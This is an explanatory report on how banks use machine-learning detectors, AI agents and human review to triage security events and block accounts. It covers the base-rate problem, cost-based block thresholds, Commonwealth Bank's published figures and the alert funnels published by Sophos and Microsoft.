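# Machine-learning models in bank security operations: event triage, automated account blocking and the limits of human review

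## From event to alert to blocked account: the terms and the arithmetic

Large banks record almost everything that happens on their systems, including log-ins, emails, the files employees open and the payments customers make. No staff could read all of these records, so banks use software to pick out the few that may point to a break-in or a theft. Some of this software applies fixed rules that people have written, such as "more than five failed log-ins in a minute". The rest uses machine-learning models, which are programs that learn their criteria from past examples and usually return a score or a probability. Much of what the software picks out goes to a person, but some goes straight to another program, which locks out an employee, stops a payment or blocks a customer's access to their money before anyone has looked at the case.

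Such software makes mistakes, and a bank handles so many events that even a tiny error rate produces many mistakes. The number of mistakes, and how strong a suspicion should be before the bank blocks an account, can largely be calculated.

### The path from event to incident

An event is one recorded action on a system. Examples in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) include a log-in attempt, a software update being installed and an application's reply to a transaction request. Banks often call events "signals". The Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CommBank, 2023) gives the examples of sending an email, sharing a file and entering personal details in an online form. The 400 billion signals a week reported in CommBank's *Building a secure future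 together* (2024) are therefore a count of activity, most of it harmless, and not a count of attacks.

An alert is an event, or a group of events, that a rule or model has marked as suspicious. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to use software to filter events down to a subset that people can view and analyse, and to gather related records from different sources, because a single record seldom means much. Suppose an employee's account logs in at three in the morning from a country where the bank has no office. She may be on holiday, but if the account then forwards all her email to an outside address and downloads four thousand files, the bank has good reason to telephone her.

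Alerts go to the security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Its first task is triage, which means deciding which alerts to close, which to investigate and in what order. Nelson and colleagues advise against working first come, first served, and recommend setting the order by factors such as the importance of the system, how far the suspicious activity has got and how easily the organisation could recover. Related alerts that the team treats as one case form an incident. Nelson and colleagues' guide uses the word more narrowly, for an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers information or systems, or that breaks the law or security policy. Andrew Pade, who runs cyber defence operations at CommBank, gave the sequence as detection, triage, analysis and response, according to iTnews' *CBA builds two AI agents to boost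 cyber defences* (2026). He called the analysts' work monotonous because alerts arrive without their context and analysts have to piece it together.

Detection may rest on an ensemble: several models and rules whose outputs the bank combines, or applies one after another, to reach a decision.

### Three kinds of control

A bank runs at least three kinds of control that use this vocabulary, and outsiders easily take one for another.

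Cyber defence protects the bank's own systems. The suspected account usually belongs to an employee or a supplier, and blocking it by mistake keeps somebody from working.

Fraud detection means monitoring customers' accounts for theft. CommBank (2026) says it monitors more than 80 million fraud signals a day, including card and online payments and customers' interactions with its digital channels. Over a week, that is roughly one seven-hundredth of the volume its cyber defence team reports. Within fraud detection, banks distinguish fraud from scams. Ethan Teas, who runs payments at the bank, explained in CommBank's 2024 account that fraud usually involves a problem with the sender's credentials, whereas in a scam the problem is often the recipient. A scam victim logs in with her own password on her own phone and sends the money herself, so an identity check finds nothing wrong. A better clue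 may be that the money is going to a mule account, which its holder uses, knowingly or not, to receive and pass on stolen money.

Controls against money laundering serve a different purpose. The law requires banks to look for money that comes from crime, whether or not any of their own customers is losing by it, and the suspect is the customer. Banks must report suspicions to a public authority, and in many countries the law forbids them to tell the customer they have done so. A customer whose card stops working may find it hard to tell which kind of control has stopped it. The difference matters to her because the bank can generally clear up a suspicion of theft by asking whether she made the payment, but it cannot settle a suspicion of laundering that way and may not be free to explain the delay.

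The three overlap in practice. A thief can use a stolen staff log-in to take customers' money, and a mule account concerns both the fraud team and the anti-money-laundering team.

### What a bank can do, and how easily it can undo it

The table sets out the usual actions against a customer in rising order of severity, with the equivalent for staff at the end.

| Action | What it stops | How the bank undoes it | What may stay lost |
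|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nothing; the customer sees a message | Nothing to undo | A moment's attention |
| Hold | One payment or deposit | Staff or software release it | Whatever depended on the money arriving on time |
| Block | Use of the account or card until the customer verifies identity | The customer passes a check | Purchases and bills in the meantime; more for a customer without documents or a working telephone |
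| Freeze | All the money in the account | Staff examine the case and lift it | Rent, wages, late fees, a business's standing with its suppliers |
| Log-in lockout | An employee's access to the bank's systems | Staff restore access and reset credentials | The hours of work between; far more if it hits many employees at once |

The bank can reverse any of these actions by changing the setting back, but only those in the top rows have reversible consequences for the person affected.

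An automated suspension is a block, freeze or lockout that takes effect before any person has examined the case. A human in the loop must approve each action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches actions as they happen and can reverse them. Meaningful review is examination by a person who has the information, time and authority to reach a different result from the system's. Neither arrangement guarantees it. For example, a clerk who has forty seconds for each case and sees only a score is in the loop but cannot provide meaningful review.

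The case for letting software act first rests on speed. Teas observed that banks have always had time as a control, though it was "probably not documented". When a payment took a day or two to go through, staff could catch a theft before the money was out of reach. Instant payments remove that interval, so doing nothing can be as irreversible as a freeze. A hold restores the delay for the few payments that look wrong.

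### The base-rate argument

How far anyone should trust an alert depends on four quantities. The base rate is the share of all cases that are malicious. Recall is the share of malicious cases that the detector flags. A false positive is a harmless case that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are malicious. Precision matters to the person who opens the alert and to the customer it concerns, and it can be very low even when recall is high and the false-positive rate is low.

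Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied the base-rate fallacy to computer security. It began with a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive. So do 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people, or 1%. Only 99 of the 10,098 people who test positive, just under 1%, therefore have the disease. The base-rate fallacy is to judge a positive result by the test's 99% accuracy and ignore how rare the disease is.

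Bayes' rule gives the same result for any values. With base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

When b is very small, 1 − b is close to 1, so the term containing f is much larger than the other unless f is about as small as b.

Axelsson then imagined a modest computer installation: a few dozen users, 1,000,000 log records a day, and two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.00002. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one in every 100,000 harmless records, its precision would be about 66%. With a more realistic recall of 70%, precision would fall to about 58%. A rise in false alarms reduces precision far more than a drop in recall does. Axelsson calculated that at 100 false alarms a day, which a conscientious officer could in theory go through,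 at most 2% of alarms would be real, and he thought nobody would still be paying attention. He concluded that a detector in this setting needs a false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000.

Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.998% of the records in his example correctly.

Axelsson acknowledged that his probabilities were assumptions. He also acknowledged treating all intrusions as one kind and fixing the unit of analysis at ten records, although an intruder who poses as a legitimate user for weeks leaves far more traces and so gives a detector more chances to catch them. He found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, so he relied on studies of industrial control rooms, which suggested that most operators stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false. His formula applies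 to any detector, but the ones he compared with his requirement date from the 1990s. Several had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, while the best of those that look for known attack patterns came close to the requirement, in one case on simulated traffic.

Later work has mostly accepted the argument and looked for ways to cope with its consequences. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies because acting on every signal is expensive, while ignoring signals makes the detector pointless. Erbacher et al. (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argue that researchers should study false positives as closely as they study detected attacks.

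### The same arithmetic at a bank's volume

Four hundred billion events a week is about 660,000 a second. The error rates, handling times and numbers of attacks that follow are illustrative.

Suppose a detector wrongly flags one harmless event in a million, a tenth of the rate Axelsson asked for. It would still raise 400,000 false alerts a week. If an analyst needs 20 minutes to close each one, that is about 133,000 hours of work, or about 3,300 analysts working 40 hours a week. At Axelsson's rate of 1 in 100,000, the bank would need about 33,000 analysts. At one in a billion, it would have 400 false alerts a week, which three or four analysts could handle.

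| False-positive rate (illustrative) | False alerts a week | Full-time analysts at 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 4,000,000 | about 33,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 400,000 | about 3,300 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 400 | 3 to 4 |

Precision changes in the same way. If 1,000 of the week's events are malicious and the detector catches all of them, about one alert in 400 is real at a false-alarm rate of one in a million, and about seven in ten are real at a rate of one in a billion. Axelsson expected the problem to worsen because faster computers produce more records and he doubted that intrusions would increase at the same rate.

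The calculation overstates the work because it treats each false alert as a separate task, whereas false alerts come in clumps. A faulty software update can set off the same rule on ten thousand machines, and an analyst who has understood one of those alerts can close the rest. Grouping alerts into incidents saves much of the labour. Software that assembles the context for each alert, which is how Pade described one of CommBank's tools, saves some more. But halving the handling time only cuts the headcount from 3,300 to about 1,650. To reduce it to four, nearly all the false alerts would have to be filtered out before anyone sees them, and any filter will sometimes discard an alert about a real attack.

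For customers' accounts the numbers are smaller, and each false positive is a customer. Suppose an invented bank has 10 million customers, and thieves have got into the accounts of 1,000 of them. The base rate is one in 10,000, as in the doctor's example. A model with 95% recall finds 950 of the victims and misses 50. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags 9,999 of the 9,999,000 customers with nothing wrong. Of the 10,949 flagged customers, 950 are victims of theft, so the model's precision is just under 9%. Perfect recall would raise precision only to about 9.1%. To make half the flags correct, the bank would have to cut the false-positive rate roughly tenfold, to just under 0.01%.

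The model also runs repeatedly. If it scored every account each week with the same error rate, and the errors were random, about one in twenty innocent customers would be falsely flagged at least once within a year. But the errors are not random, because people who travel, send money abroad or live on irregular income look unusual every week. Fewer customers would therefore be falsely flagged, but some of them would be flagged repeatedly.

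Published figures are seldom enough to calculate a real bank's precision. iTnews' *CommBank creates opportunities for technologists to upskill with frontier AI companies*, a promotional article, reports that the bank handles more than 20 million payments and sends more than 40,000 "proactive alerts" a day. That is about one alert for every 500 payments, but the article doesn't report how many alerts were right. According to the Business Council of Australia's *CBA deploying AI at scale to help protect customers against scams*, these alerts warn customers about transactions that appear unusual. A warning is the mildest action in the table, so a bank can tolerate many mistaken ones, but 40,000 freezes a day at the same precision would be much harder to justify.

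### When to block

A probability does not by itself tell the bank what to do. Charles Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the rule: choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a thief is using the account, C_block the cost of blocking an innocent customer and C_miss the cost of leaving a theft alone. If the bank blocks, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_block. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × C_miss. Blocking is the cheaper course when

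(1 − p) × C_block < p × C_miss

and rearranging for p gives

p > C_block / (C_block + C_miss)

With illustrative costs of 50 for a wrong block and 2,000 for a missed theft, the threshold is 50/2,050, or 1 in 41, so the bank should block some customers who are very probably innocent. Among customers who only just reach the threshold, 40 of every 41 have done nothing wrong and have lost nothing to a thief. The proportion is lower among all blocked customers, since some have scores far above the threshold. This is a proper use of the method, and Elkan himself remarked that it can be rational to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

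In his own example, the threshold depends on the size of the payment. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one gains the bank $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%.

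Milder actions have lower thresholds. Suppose a mistaken warning costs 1 and warnings stop one theft in ten. If a theft loses 2,000, warning about a real one saves 200 on average. The bank should then warn whenever the probability of theft is above 1 in 201. Blocking the account at that probability would cost far more than it saved, given the costs above.

All this assumes that p is the real probability of fraud. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, Elkan's threshold can be used directly only if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. A model is calibrated if, of all the accounts it scores at 5%, about 5% turn out to be fraudulent. Many models are not calibrated. A common cause is that developers have few examples of fraud, so they train the model on a sample in which they have made fraud much more common than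 it is. Elkan showed how to correct the score for the true base rate. If half the training sample was fraud and the true rate is one in 10,000, a score of 99% means a real probability of just under 1%, as with the doctor's test. That is below the 1-in-41 threshold, but a bank that treated the score as the real probability would block the customer.

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, Ling and Sheng (2008) add that base rates and costs are interchangeable, so doubling the frequency of fraud has the same effect on the best decision as doubling the cost of a miss or halving the cost of a false positive. A bank that follows the rule will therefore block more innocent customers during a wave of fraud, even though nothing about those customers has changed.

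### Whose costs

The 50 in the example above is the bank's cost for a wrong block, which covers a telephone call, some staff time and a small chance that the customer leaves. It excludes the customer's own costs. If her missed rent, late fees and lost day bring the total to 500, the threshold at which the bank should block rises from 1 in 41 to 500/2,500, or 1 in 5.

In the invented bank, whether blocking all 10,949 flagged customers is worthwhile depends on whether the customers' costs are counted. Blocking them all prevents 950 thefts worth 1.9 million. The 9,999 wrong blocks cost the bank about 0.5 million, which leaves it 1.4 million better off. When the customers' costs are included, the total cost of the wrong blocks rises to about 5 million, and the bank and its customers together are 3.1 million worse off.

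The cost of a miss to the bank also depends on how much of the loss it must bear. If the law or the contract makes the victim bear most of it, the bank's share might be 200 instead of 2,000. Its threshold is then 50/250, again 20%, and it will let through thefts that it would have stopped if it had to refund them. A regulator can raise the bank's cost. In August 2026 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the country's banks, began Federal Court proceedings against Bendigo and Adelaide Bank over a cyberattack in 2023. Mondaq's *APRA Targets Cyber Governance Failures* gives the customers' loss as A$140,110 and the penalties sought as more than A$8 million, about 57 times as much. The case concerns known weaknesses that the bank left unrepaired, so it doesn't show the cost of a single missed alert. It does add to what a bank can lose from a successful attack, whereas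 an innocent customer's lost rent enters the bank's calculation only if a court, a regulator or the bank itself includes it.

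## Commonwealth Bank of Australia: 400 billion signals a week

Commonwealth Bank of Australia has about 16 million customers and more than 37,000 full-time-equivalent staff in Australia. Since 2023 its managers have given figures for its security work in talks and press releases. The fullest account is *Our Approach to Adopting AI*, released in February 2026. The bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, said in *CommBank releases Australian-first report outlining how it is adopting AI* (2026) that the report was meant to share what the bank had learned about adopting AI and managing the risks. The figures are the bank's own and it publishes no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often its detectors flag harmless activity or miss an attack.

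### What the bank counts

Andrew Pade said his cyber defence team had searched 240 billion online activities in the previous week, up from 80 million a week three years earlier (Commonwealth Bank, 2023). In November 2024 the bank put the number at about 400 billion a week. *Commonwealth Bank in Australia Deploys Custom AI Threat Hunter* (Apostol, 2026) reported a similar number from a talk Pade gave in Sydney that March.

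| Date | Figure as given | Per week | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2020 | 80 million a week | 80 million | Activity on the bank's systems |
| October 2023 | 240 billion a week | 240 billion | The same |
| November 2024 | About 400 billion a week | 400 billion | The same |
| March 2026 | Over 400 billion a week | 400 billion | The same |
| July to December 2025 | 80 million a day | 560 million | Events screened for fraud and scams against customers |

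By these figures, the count rose 3,000-fold in three years, then by two-thirds in about thirteen months, and hardly at all in the next sixteen. Growth may have levelled off, or the bank may have kept using a round number.

Some press reports have mistakenly given the early figure of 80 million as daily instead of weekly, which would put the starting point at 560 million a week and the growth at about 700-fold instead of 5,000-fold. The mistake is easy to make because the bank has a separate figure of 80 million a day for fraud screening, which covers payments, password resets and changes of address.

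Most of the 400 billion signals a week must be records that machines make automatically, for example when a laptop checks for updates or one server responds to another. The bank's own examples of a signal are things people do, such as sending an email or filling in a form, but people could not produce that many. Divided among 37,000 staff, the total is about 10.8 million signals each per week, or 18 a second, day and night. Divided among all 16 million customers, it is still 25,000 each per week.

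The number of signals goes up when the bank connects another system to its monitoring, or moves software to a service that logs every request, whether or not anyone is attacking the bank. In 2023 the bank pointed to the general shift towards online services, and Pade said that a security team wants tools that can monitor as much of the network as possible.

Attacks have probably increased as well. Clubic's *Cette banque australienne prouve qu'une IA maison peut sauver des millions* attributes part of the rise to attackers who reuse the same malicious code, some of it written with AI, and change only the bait. The weekly total cannot confirm this because attacks barely change it. If malicious signals rose from one million to ten million, a total of 400 billion would grow by about 0.002%.

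Apostol wrote that "malicious network activity" had grown to more than 400 billion events, but that figure counts everything the bank records, and only a small part of it is hostile. In 2023 Pade spoke of "infinite signals" and said the figure "doesn't mean anything to us now", according to Abbott (2023), in *How CBA Is Managing Cyber Security in an Age of ‘Infinite Signals’*.

JPMorgan Chase had to correct the same confusion in public. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Mary Callahan Erdoes, who runs its asset and wealth management division, said that people were trying to hack into the bank 45 billion times a day, twice as often as a year earlier. Finextra's *JPMorgan faces rising number of hacking attempts* reports that the bank then explained she had meant activity observed on its technology, "malicious or not", such as employees logging in to virtual desktops and automated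 scanning aimed at nobody in particular. CNN's *JPMorgan Chase says hacking attempts are increasing* (2024) dropped the number and added a clarification. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan warns of increased hacker threats* (2024) also printed the bank's explanation, but its opening still reported that more hackers were trying to get in.

JPMorgan's 45 billion a day is 315 billion a week. Commonwealth Bank's figure later that year was about a quarter higher, although JPMorgan's 62,000 technologists outnumber Commonwealth Bank's entire Australian workforce. The two banks probably collect different records, and may divide the same activity into records differently, so the higher figure doesn't show that the smaller bank faces more attacks. Standard Chartered, a British bank, gives no event count. Alvaro Garrido, its chief information officer for security and data, instead spoke of terabytes of telemetry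 a day in Frontier Enterprise's *The bank built on telemetry and ML*. Telemetry is the stream of records that devices send out automatically, and its size in bytes is no better a measure of danger than the number of events.

### What the software handles and what analysts decide

Threats are a much narrower category than signals. In 2023 Pade said that about 90% of the cyberthreats the bank sees are "commodity" threats, common attacks that use ready-made tools, and that machines deal with them. According to Abbott, most of the threats the bank blocks are three or four years old, because criminals can download older packages cheaply and use them in bulk. These threats are the easiest to handle automatically, since detectors that look for known patterns came closest to meeting Axelsson's requirement.

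The 90% covers only the threats that the bank notices, and it is given without a total, so the 10% left for analysts could be 100 threats a week or 100,000. Pade said that his team had not grown while the count rose from 80 million to 240 billion. At that volume, even a tiny false-positive rate would require a great many analysts, so software must be discarding almost everything before a person sees it.

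"Dealt with" can also mean anything from deleting an infected attachment, which barely affects the recipient, to locking an employee out of her account, which stops her working. Abbott described models that detect when an intruder has taken over a workstation or user account by comparing its behaviour with its normal pattern. The bank has not disclosed whether software then locks the account automatically or passes the case to an analyst, so its 90% figure cannot be used as a measure of automated suspension.

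The bank also plants decoys, which are systems that look valuable to an intruder who does not know the network and that alert the security team when someone touches them. Decoys avoid much of the base-rate problem. Employees have almost no legitimate reason to open a fake database, so almost none of the harmless activity that would swamp an ordinary detector reaches it, and an alert from a decoy is far more likely to be real. The drawback is low recall, because a decoy cannot detect an intruder who goes elsewhere.

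Two newer tools work on the cases that are left for people. One is an agent, a program that carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision. It does threat hunting, the search for signs of an attack that has set off no alert. According to iTnews, it went into production in about March 2025. It uses new intelligence, such as published research on an attack method, to form a hypothesis about how an attacker might use the method against the bank. It then checks the bank's applications, both in its own data centres and in the cloud, and returns findings for an analyst to review. Analysts used to need a couple of days for this, partly because they had to find each system and its owner. The agent needs about 30 minutes and can begin overnight, as soon as the intelligence arrives.

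Pade also said that the agent takes over up to 70% of the work that would have fallen to analysts, which is the more useful figure for the team. If the couple of days were two eight-hour days and made up 70% of a hunt, the whole hunt took almost three days, and about seven hours of it still need a person. Each analyst could then handle roughly three times as many hunts as before. Running without a break at 30 minutes a hunt, the agent could complete 336 a week, which would create enough review work for nearly 60 analysts. The bank therefore has to choose which hunts are worth starting, or analysts will have to rush their reviews.

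Pade said that most hunts lead to no action, which is to be expected when each one begins from a possibility. But this makes the analyst's review harder. She can confirm an intrusion by looking at the records the agent points to, but to confirm that there was none, she would have to repeat at least part of the search the agent was meant to save her from doing. Pade said the findings go to an analyst "for peer review" but did not explain how much of a negative result the analyst checks.

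Building the tools took longer than the bank expected. Pade said in 2023 that his staff had to design around hallucinations, which are plausible but wrong answers. A first attempt at an agent failed, according to Clubic, and the bank got a working tool only after it brought its analysts into the design. Its red team, which attacks the bank's own systems to find weaknesses, also found that AI-generated reports could reach different conclusions from the same test. The bank responded by adding fixed checkpoints to the process, a change that Pade called "a real mind shift" for red teams in Apostol's account. Repeatability also matters for oversight, because if a second run gives a different answer, the reviewer has to know whether the network has changed or only the wording of the output.

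The other tool, the response agent, prepares alerts for triage. It gathers the context of an alert, compares it with similar past events, predicts what may happen next and presents the results to the analyst. Pade said the bank's mean time to detect, the average delay before the team notices a problem, had fallen by "a couple of hours". He gave no starting value, so the percentage improvement can't be calculated.

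The analyst still decides whether the activity is an attack, what to repair and who should do it. In 2023 Pade described technology as moving "to the left" and people "to the right" along the sequence from detection to response. People therefore handle fewer cases, where their decisions have serious consequences. But software discards nearly all the signals in the early steps, and an attack discarded there never reaches an analyst. The response agent also determines which history the analyst sees first. If a colleague wrongly closed a similar alert in the past, that precedent could make a real attack look routine.

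### Forty thousand warnings a day

The customer-facing figure that Commonwealth Bank publicises most is the number of warnings its app sends, which the bank says averaged 40,355 a day. More than 9.4 million customers use the app, so each received between one and two warnings a year on average.

A wrong warning costs little because the customer can correct it herself. If the app questions a payment to her builder, she knows at once whether he is her builder, which the bank does not, and she carries on. A wrong block lasts until she has reached the bank and proved who she is. If a warning takes half a minute to read, a day's warnings take up about 340 hours of customers' time altogether, even if every one of them is mistaken. If the bank blocked the same customers instead, and each needed two hours to sort it out, they would lose about 80,000 hours. (Both handling times are illustrative.)

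A warning works only if the customer pays attention. A scam victim who believes the scammer's story may dismiss it, and a customer who has seen several mistaken warnings may stop reading them, much like the control-room operators in the studies Axelsson relied on. In its account, the bank does not say how many customers cancelled a payment after a warning, or how many of the payments were fraudulent. It also does not give the number of payments held or accounts blocked, where mistakes would harm customers most.

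The bank does report that customers' fraud losses fell by more than 20% between the first half of the 2025 financial year and the first half of the 2026 financial year, and it gives its detection technology some of the credit. Lower losses don't measure false positives, because a bank that refused every payment would have no fraud losses.

The bank's closest published figure to an accuracy rate covers purchases made online or by telephone, where the seller never sees the card. The bank built a model that gives each of these transactions a risk score, using transaction and customer data and indicators from confirmed frauds. Adding the score to the detection platform raised "alert accuracy" by more than 14% on average in 2025 and cut potential losses by about A$29 million. The bank does not define accuracy or give its starting level. If accuracy means precision, the share of alerts that are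 correct, and it was 10% before, a relative increase of 14% would bring it to 11.4%, while an increase of 14 percentage points would bring it to 24%. The A$29 million is an estimate, since nobody can observe the losses that would otherwise have occurred.

The bank could calculate better figures. It gives its developers tools for comparing outcomes, accuracy and error rates between groups of customers, and its independent reviewers assess a model's performance before launch. It has a fair reason to keep some results private, because a thief who knows which payments a rule misses can make similar ones. That reason does not apply to an overall figure, such as the share of blocked customers who turned out to be innocent, because a thief would learn almost nothing from it.

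### An agent that drafts fraud rules

In April 2026 CommBank announced another agent, this one for fraud. It looks for new patterns in payments data, estimates how serious they are and proposes rules to intercept them. The bank built it in three months, and it has helped develop or update three quarters of the bank's card-fraud rules. That share would include both new rules and old ones in which only a threshold was changed.

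The bank discloses that its fraud analytics team must approve each new rule before the bank uses it, which it calls human-in-the-loop oversight. However, the reviewers approve only the rule, not its later effect on each customer. If an approved rule wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the bank's 20 million daily payments, it would produce 2,000 mistakes a day, and nobody would have reviewed any of them beforehand. That may be acceptable if the rule only triggers a warning, but if it blocks a card, the suspension is automated even though a person approved the rule.

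Reviewing rules can still be worth more than reviewing cases, since one good decision can prevent thousands of errors, but this depends on what the reviewers do. They could run a proposed rule against last month's payments, count the legitimate ones it would have stopped and check whether these belong mostly to one group of customers, such as people who send money abroad. The bank has not said what tests it uses, how long a review takes or how many proposals the team rejects. The number of rejections would be particularly useful to know, because regular rejections would show that the reviewers are exercising judgement. If they approve every rule, the agent may be excellent or they may have stopped checking.

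The bank can have a person examine each case when the numbers are small, as it does with abusive payment messages. In 2019 it found, in a three-month sample, that more than 8,000 customers had received several transfers of less than A$1 with abusive messages in the payment description. It first used a filter for abusive words, which missed subtler cases, and then built a model that looks for sustained patterns of abuse. The model now identifies more than 3,600 cases a year, or about ten a day. A specialist team reviews them and needs the customer's consent before it sends a warning letter or restricts the sender's digital banking.

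The team has time to exercise judgement on ten cases a day, which it would not have with 40,000. However, the bank retrains the model on cases that the team has confirmed as abusive, so abuse that the model misses will not enter the training data this way. The bank would need another source, such as complaints from victims, to learn about it.

### Principles and complaints

The bank treats AI as a "material risk type", which means its board sets a limit each year on how much AI risk to accept, as it does for lending, according to iTnews' *CBA sets up dedicated AI risk committee for governance*. An AI risk committee advises on the more hazardous uses. Before the bank deploys a model, someone other than its developer must review it and an authorised person must approve it. Later changes may need a fresh review, depending on their size. When something goes wrong, staff must record the incident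 and look for the root cause, and the person responsible decides whether the bank owes customers a remedy.

These extensive controls all operate inside the bank. A customer who believes a model has wrongly stopped her payment needs a way to challenge the decision from outside. Australia's government published eight voluntary AI ethics principles in 2019. One of them, contestability, is that people significantly affected by an AI system should have a timely process for challenging its use or outcome.

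Commonwealth Bank's own six principles cover environmental and social impact, fairness, transparency, privacy and data protection, reliability and security, and accountability. They do not include contestability, which is one of the national principles. The bank took part in the government's 2019 pilot of the national principles and cites them as one of the influences on its own. Its test case in the pilot was Bill Sense, an app feature that predicts a customer's coming bills. A customer can challenge a prediction by changing the amount on her screen, but she cannot correct a blocked account in the same way.

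Customers keep their legal rights even though contestability is not on the list, and they can complain to the bank about its products, services and outcomes. The bank undertakes to acknowledge, record and resolve complaints and to keep customers informed. This is a general process, and the bank's account does not mention a separate route for decisions made by a model, a deadline for releasing money or a right to have a person review the case. The accountability principle calls for human oversight of AI systems and for identifying the employees responsible for them, but it gives customers no part in that oversight.

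A customer who complains about a delayed payment may not know that a model scored it. The bank requires its AI systems to tell customers when they are dealing directly with AI, with rare exceptions, such as in fraud cases. That rule suits a chatbot, but a customer whose payment is scored in the background has not dealt with the model directly, and she sees only that the money has not arrived. For her complaint to lead to a meaningful review, the staff member who takes it would need to see which rule or score caused the delay and have the authority to overrule it.

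This becomes harder as banks pool their signals. Standard Chartered introduced a machine-learning platform for cyber defence about four years before Garrido's interview, and its models also began to detect signs of payment fraud, money laundering and sanctions evasion. The bank now brings its cyber, fraud and physical security staff together in unified centres. Commonwealth Bank has announced a similar step, a new operating model for economic crime that is scheduled to begin on 24 August 2026 and is intended to connect signals across the organisation and act on them faster. Pooling helps against criminals who steal a log-in, empty an account and launder the money, because each team would otherwise see only its own part of the crime. But a check on an innocent customer that began with an odd log-in may end as a suspicion of laundering, and the staff who answer her complaint may then no longer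 be free to tell her why the bank has stopped her money.

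## How layers of models reduce billions of events to a short list: published systems

Banks do not publish how their detectors and models work together, but some companies that sell security software do. The fullest accounts come from Sophos, a British company that monitors other organisations' networks for a fee, and Microsoft, which has described its own security operations as well as the software it sells. Both companies run quick tests that need little computing power on every event, then run slower, more demanding tests on the events that the first tests don't filter out.

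### Two funnels

*A needle in a stack of needles*, Sophos' account of a 2026 talk by its data scientist François Labrèche, follows two weeks of customers' records through each step.

| Step | What is left | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Sophos receives events | 11.8 trillion events | |
| Detectors mark suspicious events as alerts | 2.6 billion alerts | 0.02% |
| Software merges repeated and related alerts | 251.4 million | about 10% |
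| Software removes alerts about activity known to be harmless | 211 million | 84% |
| Only alerts rated high or critical go forward | 138,917 | 0.07% |
| A model closes the alerts least likely to be threats | 81,573 | 59% |

Sophos took in about 145 million events for every alert left at the end of the chain. The final list averaged fewer than 50 alerts per customer over the fortnight. At 20 minutes per alert, reviewing the whole list would take about 340 full-time analysts, compared with nearly 11 million for the 2.6 billion alerts near the start of the chain.

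The last and most elaborate model removes only 57,344 alerts, while a much simpler test just before it removes 99.9% of those it receives. Each detector gives its alerts a fixed severity rating, and the test passes on only those rated "high" or above. Sophos admits that the rating is not always precise. It keeps the lower-rated alerts as background, but analysts look at them only when something else has drawn their attention to the same user or machine.

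In Microsoft's shorter funnel for its own company, about 600 billion events a month yield about 10,000 alerts, 3,500 cases for analysts and 500 cases in which something needs repair. Software handles many of the routine alerts by itself, for example by deleting common malware from a laptop and reporting the deletion. About one in seven cases that reach an analyst needs action, a precision of 14% if every other case was harmless. The account is undated but probably several years old, because it uses a product name that Microsoft has since changed.

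Neither funnel has a figure for recall. If Microsoft's detectors had missed half of all attacks, the published numbers could look exactly the same.

### From raw events to separate alerts

Filtering turns events into alerts. The simplest detectors compare an event with a list of web addresses or files already known to be malicious. Others are small machine-learning models, each built for one kind of threat. One of Sophos's models estimates whether a program generated a web address, because malware often contacts its operators through such addresses. Another uses the length and wording of a command to estimate whether it came from an intruder or an ordinary maintenance script. Filtering misses an attack that triggers none of the detectors. The event then stays among the trillions of ordinary ones, and only a separate search, such as the threat hunting that Commonwealth Bank's agent does, is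 likely to find it.

Anomaly detection filters events without needing a description of the attack. It compares a new event with the history of the user or machine and raises an alert if the two differ enough. Sophos gives the example of a user who has only ever logged in to development servers and now logs in to an administrator's server. For quantities, the software can measure the difference in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much a number varies. If an employee opens 40 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10, a day when she opens 90 is five standard deviations above her average.

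However, unusual behaviour is often innocent. In a bank with 37,000 staff, if one employee in a thousand does something unusual but harmless each day, the detector raises 37 false alerts daily. New employees have no history to compare with, and the history of someone who has changed jobs reflects their old role. An intruder can also increase their activity slowly enough that the software learns to treat it as normal.

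The next step removes duplicates by grouping alerts that share a cause, such as the thousands from a password spray, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. The software should group alerts from a scan by source, because one source reaches many machines, but group alerts from an attack that floods a website by target, because the traffic comes from many sources. Grouping by the wrong feature leaves analysts with thousands of duplicates, or puts a second attacker's alerts into the first attacker's group, where analysts may miss them.

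Sophos then suppresses alerts that have a known innocent explanation. Many organisations run a program that probes their own network for weaknesses, and its activity looks just like an attack. Exempting that program removes many false alerts, but the exemption could also hide an intruder who took control of the machine it runs on.

### Grouping alerts into incidents

A single attack can set off alerts in an email filter, on a laptop and in a cloud service. *GraphWeaver* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes how Microsoft's security product for businesses joins such alerts. Every few minutes, the software compares alerts from the last 35 minutes with those from the last 72 hours. It links two alerts from the same organisation if they share one of 17 kinds of identifier, such as a user account, a device or an internet address, and fall within the time limit for that identifier. The limit is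 24 hours for a user account and eight hours for an internet address. Alerts linked directly or through other alerts form an incident.

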